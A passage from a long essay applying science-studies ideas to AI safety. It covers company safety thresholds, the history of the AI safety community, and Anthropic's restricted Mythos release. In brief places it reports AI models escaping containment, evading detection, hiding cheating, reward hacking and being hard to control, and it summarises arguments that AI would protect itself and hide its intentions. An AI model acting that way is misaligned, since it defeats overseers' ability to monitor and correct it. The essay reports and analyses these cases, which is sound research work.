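Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a broader criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper criticises the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. Dobbe works in the tradition of system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with dangerous software-based systems for decades. Its practitioners look for the causes of accidents in how equipment, people and organisations interact, because a system can fail even when every part works as its designer intended.

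Dobbe argues that the International AI Safety Report treats safety mainly as a technical matter, and that the analysis should include social and organisational factors from the start. He acknowledges that the report mentions the need for system-safety approaches.

The criticism fits the report's remedies better than its list of risks, which is far wider than any company's and includes job losses, threats to privacy and the concentration of the AI market. It fits the testing incidents very well. Anthropic's involved a network setting, a false description of the model's surroundings and a model that continued anyway. Testing the model by itself would probably not have revealed the open connection.

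Some of Anthropic's newer plans are closer to Dobbe's approach. When AI can automate research, the company intends to keep logs of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by its staff as well as its models. The company would still be monitoring itself, and the plan doesn't address effects on people outside it.

### Can anyone check a threshold?

Defenders of narrow frameworks can argue that narrow thresholds can be checked. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but it's hard to think of an experiment that would show whether a model is bad for democracy. A policy that covered every harm might not commit a company to anything specific.

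This is a good argument for the weapons thresholds but a much weaker one for the automated research threshold. Anthropic considers the latter met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (nine times nine).

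In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that concluding a model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

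Then on 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, said that the model had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. But an outsider has no simple way to check a threshold that depends on a company's expectations, especially when the company redacts as much evidence as Anthropic did from METR's October study. Anthropic's estimate isn't obviously better than the risk estimates made by the organisers of Asilomar, who called their own "intuitive".

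### Do other rules cover the rest?

A safety framework doesn't have to cover every harm if other policies or laws cover the rest. OpenAI has tested its new models for emotional reliance since 2025 under its ordinary safety procedures, and Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Ordinary laws on discrimination and consumer protection also apply to AI companies. The companies therefore have a better defence of a narrow framework than the Asilomar organisers had, because almost no other rules covered recombinant DNA in 1975.

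Other policies don't offer equal protection, though. The frameworks contain the companies' clearest promises to hold back a model or stop developing it, and a harm moved to another policy is usually no longer covered by such a promise.

The frameworks have also influenced the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the promises are no longer purely voluntary there. But the law defines catastrophic risk much as the companies do, in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only counts incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Jasanoff and her co-authors saw something similar after Asilomar, when an early definition of the problem became the basis for regulation.

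Outside organisations also do their own testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are starting to work inside the company. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and may well find things that OpenAI's staff have missed. But all four specialise in studying AI models, so a psychiatrist or a hospital's IT manager might complain that expertise is missing, as Ephraim Anderson did at Asilomar.

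Some outside testers choose their own questions. In 2025, researchers including staff from Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far chatbots could shift the political opinions of almost 77,000 people. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework that April, so the study shows that governments can fill some of the gaps companies leave if they fund the work. It is also strong evidence that persuasion can be measured.

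STS critics most often underrate the reply that loss of control is itself a broad concern. A model that nobody can correct or switch off would affect people everywhere, including those who never agreed to its development, and it would end any public debate about what AI is for. Anyone who cares about democratic control of technology therefore has a reason to care about this risk. But the concern doesn't settle which people should be in control. A company could keep full control of its models and still use them in ways that most of the public would reject.

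### Where the comparison with 1975 breaks down

Baltimore kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar in 1975, while AI companies' frameworks put them near the top of their lists of risks. The companies' threat models therefore cover malicious people, whom the biologists ignored, as well as accidents.

The companies also intend to release their models, so their main barriers have to work while millions of people are using the models, some of whom will try to get round them. The biologists' barriers worked by keeping an organism inside a laboratory. Releasing a model is closer to planting a modified crop than to growing bacteria in a flask, and planting modified crops was the part of genetic engineering that the Asilomar rules prepared people for least.

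The highest risk levels also have different consequences. The 1975 organisers asked researchers to put off the most dangerous experiments. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. The company was still working on that update in August 2026, when its Astra model looked as if it might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Those protections may be good enough, and OpenAI had kept many of Astra's research workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. But the public learned that the model was in the most dangerous category only two days before they could use it.

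The NIH and Anthropic also loosened their rules for different reasons. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after researchers had gathered evidence that the organisms were safer than people had feared. While its models were becoming more dangerous, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, because it didn't expect its competitors to stop.

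## Is AI safety the scientific establishment or a dissenting minority?

The ideas behind the AI companies' threat models came from a movement that most AI researchers ignored until about ten years ago. STS scholars have often sided with people whom scientific institutions ignored, such as the sheep farmers and the AIDS activists, but those who write about AI safety have mostly criticised the movement as rich, close-knit and too influential. These descriptions can both be true, because a group can be marginal in science and still have generous funders.

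### Early warnings

The first well-known warnings came from inside a university. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that as machines became more capable, the "dominance of the machine" would come "nearer and nearer". But the modern field dates from the 2000s, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who never went to university, co-founded the non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published much of his work on blogs. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and neither man did machine-learning research.

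Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument in two steps. The first is that a machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, however pointless it seems to people. The second is that almost any final goal gives the machine reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and hide its intentions while it is still weak, because all of these make success more likely. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the argument, no machine was capable enough to test it on.

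Prominent machine-learning researchers were mostly unimpressed by warnings about AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni reported this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat, although he had asked them only about timing.

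According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed alignment work as fringe until recently, and those who cared about it built their own institutions outside universities. But academia never excluded it completely. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 a landmark and lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in August 2016. The center's founder, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had co-written the standard AI textbook. Also in 2016, a group that included researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It turned the philosophers' worry into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

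### Hinton and Bengio change sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Both then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

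In an October essay, Bengio (2026) admits that he minimised his colleagues' warnings for a long time. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and other people would fix the problem first. ChatGPT changed his mind because it was much more advanced than he had expected.

Once Hinton and Bengio had joined them, people who worried about extinction from AI could appeal to scientific authority. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, and a week later *The Washington Post* traced the idea to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that many of those worried were leading scientists in the field, and that it makes sense to listen when experts warn of a danger. Connelly ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study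 of Existential Risk and Price had run it before him, so they were not neutral.

Price and Connelly's better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, is that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on that probability for AI, they suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which they put at about one in 10 million flights. To dismiss the risk of extinction, an editor therefore needs to be extremely confident, and they doubt that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise for that.

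### What do AI researchers think?

Katja Grace, who studied the 1975 Asilomar conference, has also run the best-known surveys of AI researchers with colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere. They invited people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The table shows the number of replies to each survey and respondents' median probability for each outcome.

| Year | Replies (response rate) | Outcome | Median |
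|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | Same survey | People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The two outcomes from 2022 | 5% and 10% |
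| 2023 | Same survey | AI causes the outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

In 2016, a year after Ng's remark about Mars, the typical researcher already gave a one-in-twenty chance of something terrible happening. So the field as a whole was probably less dismissive than its best-known spokesmen, although few of its members did anything about the risk.

The numbers are shaky. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The two questions went to different respondents, and people often find a specific story more plausible than the broad category it belongs to. The 10% figure from 2022 comes from only 162 answers. Most of the people invited didn't reply to the surveys, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Respondents weren't generally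 pessimistic, either; in 2023 about two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

In February 2025 Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the second step of the argument that Häggström describes. Field suggested that unfamiliarity with such ideas explains some of the disagreement. This explanation applies the deficit model to scientists instead of the public. It may be partly right, because people can't have rejected an argument they have never heard. But LeCun knows the argument well and still rejects it. The surveys all took place before AI models started breaking out of their tests in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the field thinks now.

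### A small field with a lot of money

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022 and published their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project started because Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund.

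The team first looked at whom the fund supported. They then analysed four activities through which the community produces and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had merged into an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

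Ahmed described the findings at more length in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The community was fairly small in 2022, but philanthropies and individual technology billionaires funded it very well. Some of the FTX money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and she told Hendrix that the professors regarded it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what the funder wanted to achieve. On the forums, people posted research without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts because they thought the problem was urgent. Ahmed and her colleagues also saw forum users suggest playing down a project's links to effective altruism.

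Much of the effort went into recruitment. The careers website 80,000 Hours described AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Student groups, boot camps and fellowships brought in newcomers. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the issue of *First Monday*, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

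Ahmed is clearly right that nobody can call the field neglected any more. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points newcomers to two mentoring programmes, seven research institutes and four funders, one of which is the British government's AI Security Institute.

But Ahmed's own account also supports the story of the excluded dissenters. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she often met people from this community at academic events, where they formed a tight group at the edge of the conversation. Many of them seemed to want, most of all, somewhere to discuss their ideas seriously and without stigma. When university departments aren't interested in a subject, people who want to work on it will probably start a forum and look for a wealthy donor.

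Many of the practices she describes are also common in young sciences. The molecular biologists at Asilomar knew each other, shared a jargon and relied heavily on reputation. The study shows how a belief spreads, not whether it is true. It is more useful for judging whether the community would notice if the belief were wrong. A researcher who comes to doubt the main premise may risk losing friends, a job and the next grant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a warning about intellectual monoculture from the study and proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field also named insularity among the community's mistakes.

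The movement also helped create the companies it now warns about. Émile Torres, a former member and now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started and find funding, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in general AI. Very few of the other outsiders STS scholars have defended had this kind of influence on an industry.

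### Influence on policy

A minority of scientists can still influence governments, as those who disputed the mainstream view of AIDS influenced Thabo Mbeki. Critics suspect something similar of AI safety. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They contrast this weak support with the idea's political success. For example, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023.

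The review probably makes the research look worse than it is. Bareis and colleagues used only journals and books indexed in two academic databases, but much of the technical work appears on forums and preprint servers. They searched in September 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. They also say the investor Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the centre of American policymaking, but he is one of the loudest opponents of AI safety.

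The AI safety community's political record is also mixed. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, found signs of the community's influence in a US Senate plan for AI, but the plan made headlines for promoting innovation.

In some settings, though, the sceptics have become the outsiders. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares going to a conference on advanced AI to attending a service of someone else's religion. He noticed that people in policy meetings apologised for sounding like sceptics before they raised doubts. He also called the technology "hopelessly stupid", an opinion that has aged badly, since AI models were breaking into companies' networks within a year. But his observation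 about who feels free to speak doesn't depend on how good the models are.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Nearly everyone agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people, but the technical researchers valued studies with human subjects less than the others did, and worked less often with other disciplines. Most participants lived in North America or Europe, so the survey can't show how researchers elsewhere see the field.

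Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar in London, shares Blue and Hogan's worry and has complained that AI safety draws attention away from other issues. Häggström, who is on the safety side, cites two early studies that suggest otherwise. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023 along with publicity about extinction. In the other, an experiment, people became more supportive of work on AI ethics after reading about AI safety. Häggström doesn't consider either study conclusive.

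### The dissent of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI doing pretraining research, which aims to make models more capable. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

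Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is a good deal more alarming than the 10% in the 2022 survey, because the survey question had no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment, though Nolan calls the two figures close. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

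Benton (2026), who also left, says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He was moving to METR, the outside evaluator. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

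On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down. "Many" is vague, so readers can't tell from the report what share of either workforce holds these views.

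Price and Connelly cite the Challenger space shuttle as a case where experts were ignored. Engineers warned that the rocket's seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought one in 100 was more realistic. If Marks is right, dissent at AI companies is odd because it has the reverse pattern, with the most worried people near the top.

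Bengio described the danger to the UN Security Council in September (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*), and he writes that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave very similar speeches. So the people who resigned and the executives they left mostly agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is acceptable to keep building the models. The usual STS remedy of making those in charge listen to a neglected view of the danger would do little here because the executives already hold that view.

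On 8 October Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He accepted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out. He has an interest in their leaving, since he also invited them to join efforts like LawZero, his own non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But Hubinger and Marks could back up Coxon's account because they still worked at Anthropic. If everyone like them left, the public would hear less and the companies would be left with the staff who worry least about safety.

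A few days later, Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). AI safety's view of the danger is now close to being the establishment view, but its advocates are still trying to persuade the people with the power to slow AI development to do so.

### The symmetry principle

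In 1976 the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor proposed a rule for explaining why scientists believe what they do. Historians tended to explain accepted theories by the evidence and rejected ones by money, ambition or religion. Bloor wanted them to look for the same kinds of cause in both cases, a principle STS scholars call symmetry. It doesn't imply that accepted and rejected claims are equally true.

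Critics of AI safety often look for the social causes of only one side's beliefs. Funding, friendships and ideology may well help explain why people fear extinction from AI, but critics should also ask why other researchers were so sure there was nothing to fear. Many of those researchers worked for companies that hoped to profit from AI, or had built their careers on it. Bengio's confession is direct evidence that such motives can matter.

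Häggström, on the other side, also explains the two camps' views differently. He attributes his own camp's belief in existential risk to the strength of the arguments. He finds the counterarguments of the AI ethicists who dismiss it weak, so he looks for a psychological explanation of their view. He may be right about the counterarguments, but a follower of Bloor would examine the psychology of both camps.

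Symmetry also limits what anyone can conclude from a movement's origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Timnit Gebru and Torres's argument that AI safety grew out of a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. If they are right, that is a reason to check whose interests the movement's founders had in mind. But these origins are not evidence about whether a given model will try to evade its monitors, which researchers have to find out by testing the model.

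The early ridicule of Yudkowsky does not count in the movement's favour either. Epidemiologists were right to dismiss Andrew Wakefield's claim about the MMR vaccine. Experts reject many more bad ideas than good ones, so their rejection is usually weak evidence against an idea. The best reasons to worry about losing control of AI are the arguments themselves and what models have recently done. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

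The STS scholars Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin pointed out in 1990 that a symmetrical study of a live controversy tends to help the side with less scientific credibility, because it treats that side's claims as seriously as everyone else's. Such a study would probably have helped Yudkowsky in 2015, but today it would be more likely to help Salvaggio.

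## What are technologies of humility, and what would they ask about an AI release?

Bloor's principle may explain why people disagree about AI, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do with a dangerous model. In a more practical 2003 paper, Sheila Jasanoff proposes four questions to ask of almost any project that would change society: what is its purpose, who might it harm, who gains from it, and how can anyone find these things out? She calls the methods for answering them "technologies of humility", meaning habits of thought that institutions adopt, not machines.

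### Three faults in prediction

Jasanoff contrasts these methods with "technologies of hubris", her name for the predictive methods governments use to manage technology even when uncertainty is high. Her examples are risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling.

She thinks such methods make people overconfident. Analysts concentrate on what they can measure, and because they measure it well, they and their readers come to believe they have covered every risk. Short-term, well-defined dangers then get more attention than vague, distant ones. Climate modelling is an odd example, since climate models have probably done more than anything else to draw attention to a long-term danger.

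Predictive methods can also close off political discussion. A resident who doesn't want a chemical plant in town at all can't express that objection in a table of doses. Experts decide which questions are technical, and outsiders can't easily see or challenge that decision.

The third fault is that analysts struggle to take in challenges to their own assumptions. Jasanoff's example is toxicologists who test chemicals one at a time. They have a reasonable excuse for neglecting mixtures, because 1,000 chemicals make 499,500 possible pairs, even without counting larger groups or different doses. But Jasanoff objects that analysts ignore mixtures because they are too messy to study, and officials then make decisions as if mixtures didn't matter.

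She offers technologies of humility as a complement to prediction, so a regulator would still need the toxicologists to say what each chemical does.

### The four questions

**Framing: what is the purpose?**
If officials define a problem badly, their solution will have the same defect. For example, Jasanoff says that believing violence is genetic may discourage people from looking for social causes they could address. She wants governments to review their definitions regularly, with help from the public.

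**Vulnerability** concerns who will be hurt. Risk analysts usually sort people into groups, such as children or the most exposed, by physical or biological traits. Jasanoff says this leaves out people's history, where they live and whom they know, all of which can affect how well they cope. In a heatwave, for instance, a pensioner whose neighbours check on her may cope better than one of the same age and health whose neighbours don't. Jasanoff thinks people should help analyse their own vulnerability.

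**Distribution: who benefits?** In the late 1990s a small American seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, the activist group RAFI named the technique "Terminator" and campaigned against it worldwide. Monsanto backed down while the seeds were still years from the market. A safety test would not have revealed the problem, because farmers stood to lose money and independence, not their health. Jasanoff takes the episode as a sign that large companies are bad at this kind of political analysis. She doesn't think ethics committees fill the gap, because governments often bring them in at the end to reassure the public.

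**Learning: how can we know?** People can agree that something failed and still disagree about why. After the Cumbrian sheep ban, a scientist might have concluded that the government needed better soil data, while a farmer might have concluded that it needed to listen to farmers. Jasanoff wants societies to compare such explanations openly and not settle too quickly on a single cause.

All four questions call for wider participation, but Jasanoff says participation alone is not enough. People may lack the knowledge or money to make use of a hearing, or get one only after the main choices have been made. More openness can also make a dispute worse. In 1998 a US senator pushed through a law giving the public access to data from publicly funded research. He wanted to force Harvard to release the data behind a strict air pollution standard so that opponents could attack it. If a hearing deals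 only with risk assessment, newcomers can't raise anything else. The Cambridge review board, for example, included ordinary residents but still treated the philosophical issues as outside its responsibilities.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of the four questions, because the company knew a lot about what the model could do and still had to decide who should have it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

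On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead it gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had released such models until then. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, citing Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

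A capability test can show that a model can break into a computer, but the question about purpose is why anyone needs such a model. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a way to help defenders get ahead of attackers, and giving defenders a head start makes sense on those terms. But Anthropic also says that the hacking ability came from the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, and that it eventually wants customers to use models of this class at scale. An outsider could therefore ask whether a better coding model was worth the danger it created, which Anthropic does not discuss in the announcement. Anthropic does say there that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a purpose that someone in India or Brazil might not share.

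None of this settles what Anthropic should have done in April. The model already existed, and the company expected other models to have similar abilities soon. Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have trained it would still have to decide who could use it.

Jasanoff's question about vulnerability concerns people, whereas security engineers use the word for flaws in software, which Anthropic could count. Once a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who has not updated. A large bank can install the fix within days, but a small hospital may have one technician and a scanner that runs on software its manufacturer no longer supports. A programme that finds thousands of flaws could therefore leave that hospital worse off for a while.

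Anthropic had thought about some of this. Its announcement mentions attacks on individual hospitals and schools and promises recommendations on how to install fixes faster. But no hospital group is among the named partners. Such a group might have said that its members needed technicians more than a list of flaws. Knowing that would have been useful, but it wouldn't have settled who should get the model, because the hospital's weakness is a reason both to keep the model from possible attackers and to give it to the company that makes the scanner.

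The partners were obvious beneficiaries. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and may have gained an advantage over smaller competitors. Amazon could also earn money from the model, since AWS announced on the same day that its cloud service would offer it to selected customers (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Anthropic would benefit too, because participants would have to pay once they had used up the credits.

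All 11 named partners are based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. But they write or maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so their repairs also protect people outside Glasswing. Each additional organisation with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model, so equal access would have been reckless. Asking who benefits is useful for checking details, such as whether a small supplier of hospital software had any way to apply, as Anthropic allowed maintainers of open-source software to do. It doesn't show how much inequality was justified.

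On learning, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also made some of its claims checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document, for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, though the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw was.

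At a Harvard panel in September, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argued against letting a fixed list of organisations evaluate AI models. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reports his view that the public should be able to submit bug reports, because "we don't know what we don't know". His advice was about AI evaluation in general, and it suits an ordinary chatbot better than a model whose main danger is misuse by strangers. Still, Anthropic could take reports from people affected by the programme, such as a volunteer with more reports of flaws than she can read, without giving them access to the model.

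More information might not end the argument. If few serious attacks followed, Anthropic could credit Glasswing, while a sceptic could say that the danger had been exaggerated. The absence of an epidemic after Asilomar is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Anthropic has since changed who gets access. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic made these revisions itself, though it had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

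### What Jasanoff has said about AI

Jasanoff does not appear to have commented on Glasswing. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), she said that after decades of studying risk she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". That was a fair criticism of many public warnings, but it is less fair to AI companies' threat models, which describe who might do what with a model's help.

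Her more recent statements are mostly about who has authority over technology. She gave a lecture series at Oxford in November 2025 and discussed AI, intellectual property and the environment in a podcast recorded around the same time. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), she warned against assuming that inventions serve the public good. She also argued that the political theories used to justify legal protection for inventions serve neither science nor society well.

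That autumn she also moderated a discussion at Harvard after the political scientist Allison Stanger's lecture "Who Elected Big Tech?". According to Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025), the discussion covered how citizens might regain democratic control over digital technologies. Earlier in the year, Jasanoff and the other organisers of the summit on genome editing had called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity.

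The Harvard STS Program's *The Future Must Be Human* (2026), the notice for a student town hall in March, asks why people accept AI companies' projections as inevitable. Sheila Jasanoff directs the programme, but the notice doesn't name her, so the wording may not be hers.

In August 2026 she told Farrar that access to information does not automatically give people influence, and that intellectual property rights keep a lot of knowledge from the public. She also listed seven questions to help people decide how far to leave a matter to experts, including who posed the experts' questions, what oversight the experts are under, and what mechanisms exist for settling disagreements.

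### When should the questions stop?

A practical official might object that nobody can ever finish answering Jasanoff's questions, because there is always another group that might be hurt and another way to define the problem. Delay also does harm, because flaws in software stay unfixed while people talk. A capability test at least ends with a score, which the company can compare with a threshold it set in advance.

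The best reply is that predictive methods don't contain a stopping rule either. Somebody has to choose the threshold, just as the EPA had to choose which estimate of cancer risk to use. Legislatures and courts end arguments with deadlines and votes, and they can end an inquiry based on the four questions the same way. The Cambridge board took about six months, and then the city council voted. Jasanoff's question to Farrar's readers about settling disagreements suggests she also expects an institution to do this, although she doesn't say which one should for AI.

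This answers the complaint about delay better than the complaint about weighing. Two people could agree on every answer about Glasswing and still disagree about whether protecting hospitals from attackers matters more than giving their suppliers access. Jasanoff comes closest to a rule for weighing such concerns in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where she writes that when science falls short, decisions must rest on "prudence and concern for the vulnerable". But concern for the vulnerable supports both sides of the argument about hospitals. Risk assessors who add up deaths do have a rule, though it often hides a judgment about fairness.

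Prudence is more helpful if it means preferring mistakes that can be corrected. Anthropic could add an organisation to its list later, but it could not take back what an attacker had learned from the model. That is a good argument for starting with a short list, much as the scientists at Asilomar chose to begin with strict rules that were easy to loosen. The argument isn't decisive, because a hospital can't undo an attack that a longer list might have prevented.

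Jasanoff compares the four focal points to pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force", and says they may not be enough to change institutions. Applying them would probably have improved Glasswing in small ways. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, long enough to consult a few hospital technicians in confidence. But the question about purpose would have come too late to make much difference, because Anthropic had already built the model.

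## What is upstream public engagement, and what happened when it was tried?

Upstream public engagement means involving the public while people can still change a technology's aims and design. The term compares technological development to a river, with research near the source and finished products further down. The best-known case for it is *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos.

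By 2004 British institutions were already holding discussions with the public. Wilsdon and Willis complained that these were mostly about risk and often took place after companies and governments had committed to a technology. They wanted people to ask, much earlier, who needs the technology, who will own it, and whether another way would achieve the same result.

They knew others had tried something similar. In 1994 a panel of ordinary citizens spent three days in London questioning experts on plant biotechnology, in front of more than 300 people. The panel reached conclusions, but officials did not have to act on them.

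### The Collingridge dilemma

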